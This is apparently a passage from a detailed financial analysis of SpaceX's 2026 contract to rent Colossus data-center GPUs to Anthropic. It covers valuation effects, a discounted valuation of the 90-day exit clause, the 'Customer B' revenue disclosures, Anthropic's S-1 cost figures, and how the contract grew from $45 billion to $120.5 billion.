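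Naysmith's multiple of 70 implies revenue of $25 billion. Subtracting Anthropic's $15 billion leaves $10 billion and a multiple of 175. But SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025 without Anthropic, so $10 billion is much too low. Adding a full year of the fee to the 2025 revenue is simpler, and gives a multiple of 52 with Anthropic and 94 without. Naysmith was right that the contract makes a big difference to this ratio, but on either calculation SpaceX was far more expensive relative to revenue than Nvidia, even with Anthropic's money included.

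In June, Cape Fear Advisors, a Substack newsletter that discloses its use of Anthropic's Claude, examined a valuation of SpaceX by Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University. Damodaran valued the company's equity at $1.25 trillion to $1.35 trillion, well below the offering price. He had doubled his target for SpaceX's AI revenue from $80 billion to $160 billion, partly because of what he had read in the prospectus, and he invited readers to check whether his numbers were plausible.

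The newsletter noted that the Anthropic and Google contracts had a combined headline value of almost $75 billion, close to half of Damodaran's target, but that the customers had firmly committed to only about $9 billion of this. It also pointed out that Damodaran's target was for AI products and services, on which he assumed an operating margin of 25%, whereas SpaceX was earning this money by renting out computers. The rental contracts are therefore not good evidence for his forecast.

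The second objection is stronger. The comparison with $75 billion overstates the contracts' contribution, because that sum covers about three years, while Damodaran's $160 billion target appears to be for a single year, ten years from now. At their full rates, the two contracts bring in about $26 billion a year, about a sixth of that target.

#### Dependence on one customer

SpaceX already relied heavily on the US government, which supplied $3.9 billion, or 20.9%, of its revenue in 2025. Phillips (2026), in *One Number From SpaceX's Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business*, treated this as a major weakness, because the government can cancel contracts at will or change its spending priorities. Anthropic's fee for a full year is almost four times as large, and it comes from a single customer, whereas the government revenue comes from a number of agencies with separate budgets,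 which are unlikely to all leave at once.

Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a related concern with Quiroz-Gutierrez. Because customers could leave so easily, he wondered whether renting out computers would be a permanent business for SpaceX or a one-off.

#### Weak demand for Grok

Grok had far fewer users than Anthropic's and OpenAI's products and had not kept Colossus 1 busy, which Naysmith thought was why SpaceX rented it out. Granda wrote that xAI was losing the race to build the best models, and that SpaceX had effectively admitted it by agreeing to buy Cursor for $60 billion. His colleague Harrison Rolfes said xAI's "financials look reckless".

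In August, Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told analysts that use of Grok had tripled after Grok 4.5 was released in July. She did not say how much it was used before. On the same call, Musk said he expected to use only about 10% of SpaceX's computing power to train Grok, and far more for inference and outside customers. By then, he evidently saw renting out chips as a lasting part of the business.

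A weak Grok hurts the rest of SpaceX's valuation but not necessarily the Anthropic contract, because SpaceX is less likely to take the chips back if it has no better use for them. According to Morningstar, SpaceX told investors that its potential market was worth $28.5 trillion a year and attributed 93% of that to AI, far more than it could earn by renting out data centers.

### The same fee valued in two ways

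To see how much the exit clause matters, suppose that Anthropic pays $3.75 billion at the end of every quarter for three years, starting in July 2026. The twelve payments total $45 billion and cover one month more than the contract does. This example ignores the reduced fees for May and June.

Money that arrives later is worth less today, so each payment needs discounting. SpaceX pays an average of 5.855% a year on the $25 billion of notes it sold after its listing, or about 1.43% a quarter. At that rate, twelve guaranteed payments are worth $41.1 billion today.

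Now suppose that only the first payment is certain, because of the 90-day notice, and that there is a fixed chance *p* in each quarter that the contract ends before the next payment. The second payment then arrives with probability 1 − *p*, the third with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on. The value today is the sum over all twelve quarters, *k* = 1 to 12, of

$3.75 billion × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) ÷ 1.0143^*k*

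| Chance of exit each quarter | Chance of receiving all twelve payments | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (a firm three-year contract) | 100% | $41.1 billion |
| 5% | 57% | $31.7 billion |
| 10% | 31% | $25.0 billion |
| 20% | 9% | $16.5 billion |

Even a modest chance of exit greatly reduces the contract's value, because it applies again every quarter. A chance of about one in seven each quarter cuts the value in half. The real chance is unknown and would change over the three years. It was probably low in 2026, when Anthropic badly needed chips, and would rise as its other data centers opened.

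The table also assumes that the chips earn nothing after Anthropic leaves, which is too pessimistic. In the 10% case, if SpaceX finds a new tenant after one empty quarter who pays the same price and stays until the end, the value rises from $25 billion to about $39 billion, almost as much as the firm contract. If the new tenant pays half as much, the value is about $32 billion. **The price SpaceX could charge the next customer therefore matters as much as whether Anthropic leaves.** Musk told analysts in August that prices should go up, because he thought demand for computing was growing by 200% a year or more while the output of memory chips, the main bottleneck, was growing by about 20%. If he is wrong, the half-price case is more realistic.

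These values are for revenue, before SpaceX pays for electricity and staff. Even so, they are small compared with the value of the company. The firm three-year contract is worth 2.3% of SpaceX's $1.78 trillion valuation at the offering price. The difference between the firm contract and the 10% case is $16 billion, or less than 1% of the company's value. Naysmith had a point in complaining that a six-month rental was supporting a $2 trillion valuation, but a guaranteed three-year contract could not have supported it either. The contract mattered to the share price mainly as evidence that SpaceX could keep selling computing power at high prices, to Anthropic and others, long after 2029.

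### What the third-quarter results supported

On October 20, SpaceX reported revenue of $14.6 billion for July to September, the first quarter in which Anthropic paid at least the full fee throughout. Analysts had expected $12.9 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). The AI segment had revenue of $7.6 billion, against an expected $6.5 billion. Analysts' estimates were too low even though they had sharply raised their earnings forecasts after the second quarter, when revenue was 14.6% above the consensus (Patra and Kapadia, 2026, *SpaceX postQ*).

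PitchBook's forecast was also too low. SpaceX had revenue of about $27.1 billion in the first nine months, so it needed only $10.4 billion more to reach $37.5 billion, much less than its third-quarter revenue. This was partly because Anthropic was by then paying more than the June terms required, but even at $3.75 billion a quarter from Anthropic, SpaceX would have been on course to beat the forecast. The AI segment needed about $7 billion in the fourth quarter to match Granda's prediction for AI infrastructure and X together, and it had earned more than that in the third. His $16.3 billion forecast looked too high for the contracts known in June, but SpaceX signed enough new business to make up the difference.

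SpaceX's quarterly results also supported the view of the company as a landlord, along with Burke's argument and the doubts about Grok. 杨 reports in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* (Wallstreetcn) that the AI segment made its first profit. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters story published by KSL, describes the business as closer to a cloud provider's than an AI lab's, since most of the money came from renting out capacity rather than from SpaceX's own models.

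The warning about depending on one customer soon came true. Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue for the quarter, overtaking the US government as its largest customer, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, citing Bloomberg. The only other customer above 10% supplied 16.6%, and 杨 thought this was probably several government agencies counted together. SpaceX's operating profit for the quarter was $2.8 billion, a little over half of what Anthropic paid. If Anthropic had left and its chips had stood idle, SpaceX would almost certainly have made a loss.

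The results are much weaker evidence about the risk from the exit clause. In the example above, a contract with a 10% chance of ending each quarter has a 90% chance of lasting through any one quarter, and at 20% it still has an 80% chance, so both the optimists and the pessimists should have expected one good quarter.

The results also didn't settle whether SpaceX can afford its plans. Its capital spending in the quarter was $19.6 billion, about four times what it received from Anthropic. Gerut reported that analysts expected annual capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. Investors had already shown some concern about this in August. SpaceX's shares fell 11% after its first earnings report, despite strong revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

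In August SpaceX made its most ambitious near-term forecast, that its December revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion, or $8.3 billion for the month. Musk said SpaceX would get there "if we basically did nothing". Its revenue averaged $4.9 billion a month in the third quarter. The full Google fee and the two contracts with unnamed customers should add $3.2 billion a month by December, bringing the total to about $8 billion before any growth at Starlink or any increase in what Anthropic pays under its existing agreements. The target looks reachable, but only if SpaceX delivers all the capacity for these contracts on time.

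## What did the contract cost Anthropic, and why did it agree?

By early May 2026, Anthropic had more demand for Claude than it could serve. Its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Ji reported that the company had been rationing access. Developers had run into what Axios called "aggressive rate caps", and Anthropic was moving toward charging them by usage. Colossus 1 was already running, so it could relieve the shortage within weeks.

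### The limits Anthropic raised

Anthropic raised its usage limits on the day it announced the deal. It doubled the amount of work that subscribers on Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans can do in any five-hour window with Claude Code, its programming tool. It also stopped lowering that limit at peak hours for Pro and Max users, and gave developers who build products on Claude much higher limits for the Opus models.

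Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on stage that the deal was meant to raise usage limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). In a statement quoted by Techopedia, Tom Brown wrote that Anthropic would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus" within days.

The new limits took effect before most of the new chips could have been in use. Anthropic also credited its "other recent compute deals", so the SpaceX capacity was only part of the reason for the change. Presumably Anthropic could allow more usage on its existing chips once it knew that more were coming.

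Subscriptions alone could hardly have justified the price. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. The rest, which includes all individual subscriptions, was about $3.2 billion over six months, less than the $3.75 billion that SpaceX charges for three months at the full fee.

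The deal makes more sense because Anthropic can move work between suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign jobs to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies. Running subscribers' requests in Memphis frees chips at Amazon or Google for business customers or for training. So even if Colossus ran only inference, the rest of the company may have gained as much as the subscribers did.

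### Why Anthropic did not wait for its other suppliers

Anthropic had already arranged for far more computing power than SpaceX was offering, but most of it would come later. In its May announcement, Anthropic listed an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, including nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. Another 5 gigawatts from Google and the chip designer Broadcom would begin to arrive in 2027. Colossus 1 offered a little over 0.3 gigawatts within the month.

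The Microsoft deal gives an idea of how long it usually takes to get computing capacity. Anthropic signed it in November 2025, and its minimum payments began only in November 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). SpaceX needed only days to get the first chips into service.

Anthropic also signed a $1.8 billion agreement with the cloud company Akamai in the same month, according to the business news site Verdict. That is less than SpaceX's full fee for two months, which suggests that few suppliers could offer anything like Colossus at short notice.

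### The fee compared with Anthropic's revenue

When SpaceX published the price in May, the best available figures for Anthropic's second quarter were forecasts the company had shared with investors. Reuters reported that Anthropic expected revenue above $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, figures that Verdict repeats. Both results beat the forecasts, with revenue of $11.555 billion and an operating profit of $974 million, according to figures from Anthropic's S-1 in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

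The table compares SpaceX's fee with these results. The first-quarter figures follow from the half-year totals in Anthropic's S-1. The payments are estimates based on SpaceX's revenue from Customer B, which appears to be Anthropic.

| | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic's operating profit or loss | $1.7 billion loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
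| Full fee of $3.75 billion as a share of revenue | 79% | 32% | 22% |
| Estimated payment to SpaceX | None | $1.5 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Estimated payment as a share of revenue | None | 13% | 30% |

The fee was very large for a company of Anthropic's size. At the full rate, it would have taken almost four-fifths of Anthropic's first-quarter revenue, and it was half of revenue even at the $30 billion run rate of early May. Anthropic was counting on its revenue to keep growing very fast. By the third quarter, the original fee would have taken less than a quarter of revenue, but the companies had enlarged the contract by then, so the actual payments were higher.

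### Did the reduced fee produce the second-quarter profit?

Anthropic had expected its first operating profit in the second quarter. Both ramp months fell in that quarter, so the reduced fee may explain the expected profit.

Two full monthly fees would have come to $2.5 billion, about $1.0 billion more than Anthropic seems to have paid. The difference is suspiciously close to Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million. If Anthropic had paid the full fee for May and June, with everything else unchanged, it would have roughly broken even. If it had paid the full fee for all three months of the quarter and earned nothing extra from the chips, it would have lost about $1.3 billion.

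But SpaceX charged less in May and June because it was still handing over the chips. If it delivered the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 at a steady pace through May and the other 105,000 at Colossus II through June, Anthropic would have had the use of 59% of the chips on average over the two months. It seems to have paid about 61% of the full fee. The real delivery schedule is not public, but if it was similar, Anthropic was renting fewer chips and got no discount per chip.

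The comparison with the full fee also assumes the contract was already in place. Without it, Anthropic would have saved $1.5 billion, so the deal raised its second-quarter profit only if the new chips brought in more than that in revenue. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, because Anthropic does not report revenue by data center. Anthropic may also have recorded some of the cost in different months from the payments.

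Sales growth affected the result much more. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion from the first quarter to the second, and the operating result improved by $2.6 billion. The quarter did make Anthropic's finances look better than they were, because a large new expense had only begun. Nothing public suggests that the companies planned the timing, and SpaceX had good reason to want more revenue that quarter because it was about to sell shares.

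### The third-quarter loss

Anthropic published its third-quarter results in its amended S-1 on November 2. Revenue rose 47%, but operating expenses grew faster, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss "primarily" to two costs. One was $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. The other was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations.

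The loss is weak evidence that Anthropic was overpaying for computers. Without the donation charge, which was three and a half times as large as the loss, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third, Nolan reports, which is slightly more than the loss.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin is better evidence because it excludes the donation charges and stock-based pay. The margin fell from 19% to 15%, which Anthropic attributed mainly to short-term computing. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that computing and infrastructure cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. At the earlier ratio, they would have cost about $1.7 billion less.

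Anthropic does not name the supplier of the short-term computing. The cost closely matches SpaceX's $5.03 billion in revenue from Customer B, but Cape Fear Advisors does not treat that as proof that SpaceX was the supplier.

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense totaled $9.86 billion. If $5.03 billion of that went to SpaceX, all its other suppliers together received about $4.8 billion. That is less than the $5.0 billion expense for short-term computing, so at least some of the short-term computing must have come from SpaceX. Most of it probably did, because the $4.8 billion also had to cover what Anthropic owed Amazon and Google under their long contracts. This assumes that Bloomberg is right about Customer B and that both companies recorded the same computing in the same quarter.

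The label "short-term" fits even an agreement that runs to 2029, because of the notice clause.

The premium Anthropic paid for the short-term capacity is harder to work out. If the price was a third above what a large customer would pay on a long contract, which is the low end of the earlier comparison of chip prices, the premium was $1.25 billion of the $5.0 billion. If the price was double, the premium was $2.5 billion. Anthropic would have broken even with a saving of just over 11% on the short-term computing.

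From the second quarter to the third, Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion, more than the $4.3 billion increase in its spending on computing and infrastructure. Each extra dollar of that spending came with about $1.26 of extra revenue, much less than the second-quarter average of $2.08. Anthropic also had to pay salaries and other costs, though some of the computing went into training models that it had not yet begun to sell.

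### How the contract compares with the Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals

Sean lists Anthropic's minimum required payments to its three main cloud suppliers, taken from the amended S-1. The table's monthly averages assume even payments over each contract.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Average per month | When Anthropic can stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (June terms) | About $45 billion if the contract ran to the end, about $6.5 billion firm | May 2026 to May 2029 | $1.25 billion at the full rate | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
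| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $1.4 billion | Must make up any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $0.9 billion | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $0.6 billion | After a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it has not delivered |

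The SpaceX and Microsoft contracts were about the same size over their full terms. But Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its firm commitment to SpaceX under the June terms was about 2% of that. The enlarged SpaceX contract, at up to $120.5 billion, is close to the minimum Anthropic must pay Google.

The monthly averages understate how much SpaceX mattered in 2026, because payments under the long contracts rise over time. Cape Fear Advisors reads the amended S-1 as showing that Anthropic's longer-term commitments require payments of $5.2 billion in the last three months of 2026, $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028. The original SpaceX fee of $3.75 billion a quarter would have equaled almost three-quarters of the amount for late 2026.

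The right to leave the SpaceX contract is valuable to Anthropic because its revenue could fall quickly. Kahn points out that many of its customers can cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its computing bill regardless of sales. In June 2026 it had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue. By October it had promised at least $475 billion to cloud companies. If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon their minimums, but it could drop SpaceX within months. This flexibility is a reason to accept a higher price per chip, as long as the arrangement is temporary.

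Anthropic describes its short-term computing as temporary and plans to replace it with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct, a program in which partners build and run data centers for the company and Anthropic leases the chips. Forlini reports that the rent for the first of these leases is $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic is therefore giving up a great deal of flexibility for the lower price.

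### The risk of renting from a rival

All of Anthropic's large cloud suppliers compete with it to some degree. In its own S-1, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity is short, and that they could learn things about its business that "could inform their competitive strategies". Both warnings apply to SpaceX, which develops Grok and can presumably see how heavily Anthropic uses the machines.

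SpaceX has less reason than Amazon, Google and Microsoft to want Anthropic to succeed. Those three have invested in Anthropic and use its models, so they would hurt their own investment by taking capacity away from it. SpaceX has disclosed no stake in Anthropic, so as far as the public record shows, it would lose only the rent by doing the same, and in a shortage it could probably find another tenant. Musk had also said publicly that he might want the chips back.

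If SpaceX had given notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would have had to replace about 325,000 GPUs by November and would probably have had to bring back some of the limits it had just lifted. That would have been a serious setback, but without the deal Anthropic would have kept those limits all along. At worst, it would have paid a high price for about six months of relief from them and then had the trouble of moving out.

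Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX would become more dangerous the longer the deal lasted, because Anthropic would keep adding customers who relied on the chips. By the third quarter, SpaceX apparently accounted for about half of Anthropic's spending on computing. Its share of the computing power was probably smaller, since Anthropic was paying SpaceX more per unit than it paid other suppliers.

In an analyst note published before Anthropic's S-1, PitchBook (2026) called for a credible "post-2029 multivendor strategy" and warned that investors would otherwise keep demanding a discount for the risk. The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which run to 2033 or later, largely provide such a strategy.

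Anthropic has committed roughly $895 billion in total, mostly for computing, but $213.8 billion of that either depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or a building, or can be terminated. Part of the agreement with the cloud company Lambda, worth $34.9 billion, ends if Lambda cannot secure a lease for its facility. Anthropic added a warning to its amended S-1 that such capacity might arrive late, cost more or never arrive. It expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027. If the rest of the capacity is delayed, Anthropic will need SpaceX's chips for longer, and SpaceX will be in a good position to raise the price.

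## How were the terms changed after SpaceX's listing?

By autumn 2026, Anthropic was paying SpaceX under a larger contract than the one in SpaceX's prospectus. SpaceX stopped naming Anthropic in its filings after the June listing, so the new terms became public through Anthropic's preparations to sell shares.

### From $45 billion to $120.5 billion

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1 on June 1, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). On September 29, Reuters cited a copy of the draft in reporting that Anthropic could spend up to $84.5 billion with SpaceX under agreements running into 2029. Most of the terms still allowed cancellation on 90 days' notice, according to 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure over ten years, so SpaceX's share could be about a sixth.

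Reuters had probably seen a later version than the June 1 one. SpaceX's final prospectus, dated June 12, still listed the fee as $1.25 billion a month, or about $45 billion over the full term.

凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), another Chinese account of the Reuters story, compares the $84.5 billion with the "at least" $42.5 billion it says Anthropic had to pay under the May terms. The comparison shows roughly how much the deal had grown, though Anthropic could leave before paying either sum in full.

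When Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26, the total had risen to $120.5 billion. In the passage quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic writes that it "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX.AI LLC between May and October. The fee would be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December.

The total had risen by $36 billion in four weeks. The companies may have enlarged the deal again in October, or the draft may have been out of date when Reuters saw it. The figures for other suppliers rose too. On October 21 Parekh was still giving the draft's figures of $111 billion for Google and $31 billion for Microsoft, while the minimums in Anthropic's amended S-1 of November 2 are $121.3 billion for Google and $44.9 billion for Microsoft.

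| | SpaceX's S-1 (May 20) | SpaceX's Amendment No. 1 (June 1) | Anthropic's S-1 (October 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December 2026 |
| Full-term value | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion | Same | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | May 2029 | In 2029, month not given |
| First date for notice | May 3, 2026 | August 3, 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
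| Earliest end | August 1, 2026 | November 1, 2026 | April 2027 and the end of May 2027 |

The dates for notice in the May and June columns assume that the clock started when the companies signed on May 3.

### Customer B

The same money also appears in SpaceX's quarterly reports as revenue from an unnamed "Customer B". That customer accounted for 19.5% of revenue in the second quarter, or about $1.5 billion, and 34.5% in the third, or $5.03 billion.

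Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic on October 29, citing one person who asked not to be named because the information was private. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond, Stanciuc reports.

The identification of Customer B as Anthropic comes from a single anonymous source, but SpaceX's own figures make any other customer unlikely. SpaceX reported that Customer B supplied 24.2% of its revenue for the first nine months of the year, or $6.56 billion of about $27.1 billion. Customer B's amounts for the second and third quarters add up to $6.55 billion, so it paid almost nothing in the first quarter. That rules out the US government and fits a contract signed in May. Of the customers SpaceX had disclosed by name, only Anthropic had a contract close to large enough. Google's full fee of $920 million a month did not start until October.

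Neither company has confirmed the link in a filing, so Cape Fear Advisors call it "sound and short of certain". That seems slightly too cautious given the arithmetic.

If Customer B is Anthropic, Anthropic supplied two-thirds of the third-quarter revenue of SpaceX's AI segment, now called Super Intelligence. Within that segment, AI solutions and infrastructure brought in $7.02 billion, up from $359 million a year earlier, according to a report on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026). Subtracting Customer B's share leaves about $2 billion for Grok, Cursor and every other cloud customer. SpaceX's shares fell 0.9% on the day of Bloomberg's report and another 1.7% after hours, 杨 notes.

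#### Signs of a growing fee

Customer B paid $5.03 billion from July to September, an average of $1.68 billion a month. That total is more than the $3.75 billion Anthropic would have paid for the quarter under the June terms, but the monthly average is far below the $3.1 billion a month due from December. An average between the two rates is consistent with SpaceX adding capacity month by month.

To see whether the pace fits, suppose that Anthropic paid $1.25 billion in July and that the fee then rose by the same amount every month. The increase would have to be about $430 million to produce the quarter's total:

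| Month in 2026 | Fee with a steady increase |
|---|---|
| July | $1.25 billion |
| August | $1.68 billion |
| September | $2.10 billion |
| October | $2.53 billion |
| November | $2.95 billion |
| December | $3.1 billion (full delivery) |

The fee would reach its full level in December, as Anthropic said it would. The real fees probably rose in jumps as SpaceX finished blocks of chips, so the monthly figures are only illustrative. But on any schedule, Anthropic was paying for extra capacity by September, before the public knew that the deal had grown. If the fee rose steadily, Anthropic would have paid SpaceX a total of about $12 billion by the end of November.

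### When can either company leave now?

Both companies kept the right to end either agreement on 90 days' notice, but they can use it only after "initial non-cancelable periods ending in January 2027 and March 2027", one for each agreement.

The passage does not give exact days, so the earliest end date for each agreement can only be given as a range. For the first agreement, the range runs from April 1 (with notice on January 1) to May 1 (with notice on January 31). For the second, it runs from May 30 to June 29. Cape Fear Advisors put the two exits in early April and at the end of May, which is correct only if the initial periods end at the start of the month.

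The press took the months as the first dates for giving notice, as in 凤凰网's *Anthropic成SpaceX最大单一客户* (2026), and that is the more natural reading. But like the June wording, the sentence could also allow notice during an initial period, in which case either company could have sent notice in October or early November 2026 and left the first agreement in January.

#### Did the companies really agree to a longer lock-in?

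Musk had said in May that SpaceX wanted a short deal. SpaceX then appears to have accepted a longer commitment, since the first date for notice moved from August 2026 to January 2027. Cape Fear Advisors describe the change as the same exit clause "with more months in front of it".

A less dramatic explanation is that the initial period is still three months, as it was under the June terms, but started again with the new chips. If SpaceX started delivering one batch of new capacity at the beginning of October and another at the beginning of December, the three months would end in early January for the first batch and early March for the second. Google's contract has the same pattern, with full payments from October and no notice until after December 31.

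SpaceX's August report is compatible with either explanation. It describes the initial period in its cloud contracts as "generally, a number of months", whereas the June filing specified three months. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the companies have not disclosed when the new initial periods began.

The new terms greatly increase the minimum Anthropic must pay. From December, it owes $3.1 billion a month until the first agreement can end, and then the fee for the second agreement for about two more months. The S-1 does not split the fee between the two agreements. If one covers the original $1.25 billion and the other the added $1.85 billion, the payments from December onward total $15 billion to $19 billion, depending on which agreement ends first and on the exact days. Adding the $12 billion paid by then gives a binding minimum of about $27 billion to $31 billion,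 more than four times the $6.5 billion under the June terms. The minimum is now about a quarter of the contract's full-term value, up from a seventh under the June terms.

Anthropic's amended S-1 allows a rough check of the estimates above, which put firm payments to SpaceX at $20 billion to $25 billion for the year to September 2027, including October and November. Cape Fear Advisors report that Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion on all its commitments that year, and that about $45.8 billion was due under longer-term commitments. If the $45.8 billion is part of the $69.8 billion, about $24 billion is left for everything else, which is within the estimated range. Anthropic doesn't break down that remainder, so the match could be a coincidence.

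After the initial periods, each company will again be committed for only 90 days at a time. Ninety days at the full fee comes to about $9.3 billion, up from $3.75 billion under the earlier terms.

### Does the contract still end in May 2029?

Anthropic's S-1 gives the end only as a date in 2029. The total suggests that it is later than May.

If Anthropic paid $12 billion by the end of November 2026, $108.5 billion of the maximum would remain. At $3.1 billion a month, that would last 35 months, until the end of October 2029. Cape Fear Advisors did the same calculation before assuming anything about how fast the fee rose, and got a range from late July to early December 2029.

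If the contract ended in May 2029, Anthropic would pay the full fee for only 30 months. It would pay about $105 billion in total, $15.5 billion less than the stated maximum. To reach the $120.5 billion maximum by then, it would have to pay about $3.6 billion a month, which is too far from $3.1 billion for rounding to explain the difference.

If the original capacity still ended in May 2029, the payments would come to only about $118 billion, even if the added capacity ran to the last day of 2029. Rounding in the monthly fee could just about account for the shortfall.

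The most likely explanation seems to be that the contract for most of the capacity ends later. SpaceX's October report describes its cloud contracts as "typically three years", and three years from the autumn of 2026 would end in the autumn of 2029. The main doubt is whether "up to" includes capacity that Anthropic can order but has not. If it does, the contract could still end in May with billions unspent.

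Cape Fear Advisors hoped to learn the end date from the S-1's table of payments by year, which was still blank in October. Anthropic added figures on November 2, but they apparently leave out most or all of the SpaceX fees. The table shows $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026, when SpaceX alone should receive about $8.6 billion.

### Was Anthropic one of SpaceX's unnamed customers?

SpaceX announced two contracts without naming the buyers. The one announced in July starts in October, and the one announced in September starts on December 1. Three-month initial periods starting then would end in January and March. The July contract lasts six months, about as long as a three-month initial period plus 90 days' notice, so its $6.7 billion could be the firm part of a longer agreement.

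The fees match less closely, because adding the two contracts to the original $1.25 billion would bring Anthropic's bill to about $3.5 billion a month, not $3.1 billion.

The September contract alone is a better match. Without it, Anthropic would pay about $2.0 billion a month, close to the September estimate in the table of rising fees. A little over 32 months of payments at $1.11 billion a month also comes to $36 billion, which is how much the total grew between the draft Reuters saw and the public S-1.

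This doesn't prove that the September buyer was Anthropic, because SpaceX gives other customers similar initial periods, and any buyer whose chips arrived in October or December would have similar dates. The News International counted the buyer as SpaceX's fourth billion-dollar AI customer, which would rule out Anthropic, but it is unclear how the newspaper knew. If the buyer was Anthropic, SpaceX had one fewer large customer than its announcements implied and depended even more on Anthropic.

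### The contract in early December 2026

Anthropic's amended S-1 of November 2 kept the end dates of the initial periods in January and March 2027. On the usual reading of those dates, neither company could yet give notice in early December.

Cape Fear Advisors still expect Anthropic to drop SpaceX before any other supplier. That is plausible in the long run, but spring 2027 looks early, because Anthropic would have to find a great deal of capacity very quickly. A full year of the SpaceX contract costs $37.2 billion, compared with the $45.8 billion due under all the longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027.

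Borrowing conditions could delay the replacements further. On October 25 Musk wrote on X that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centers. He expected most of the 200 or more "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing, to fail or merge. Musk gains if customers believe this, since SpaceX competes with those companies and can also rely on its rocket and Starlink businesses. But several of Anthropic's future suppliers need outside financing, and Cape Fear Advisors concludes that if Musk is right, the SpaceX contract is the one that will last.

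SpaceX also had to deliver the rest of the chips. At Google's price per GPU-hour, the added $1.85 billion a month would rent about 220,000 GPUs. At Anthropic's average price in June, which includes many older chips, it would rent about 480,000. Musk planned to have more than a million GPUs running at Colossus II by the end of the year, according to 凤凰网. Either number would fit within that total if SpaceX reached it.

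SpaceX's fourth-quarter results, due in early 2027, should show whether the new capacity arrived on time. If deliveries increased steadily and were complete in December, Customer B (Anthropic) would account for about $8.6 billion of the quarter's revenue. A figure near $6 billion would mean that Anthropic was still paying about $2 billion a month and that much of the new capacity had come late.
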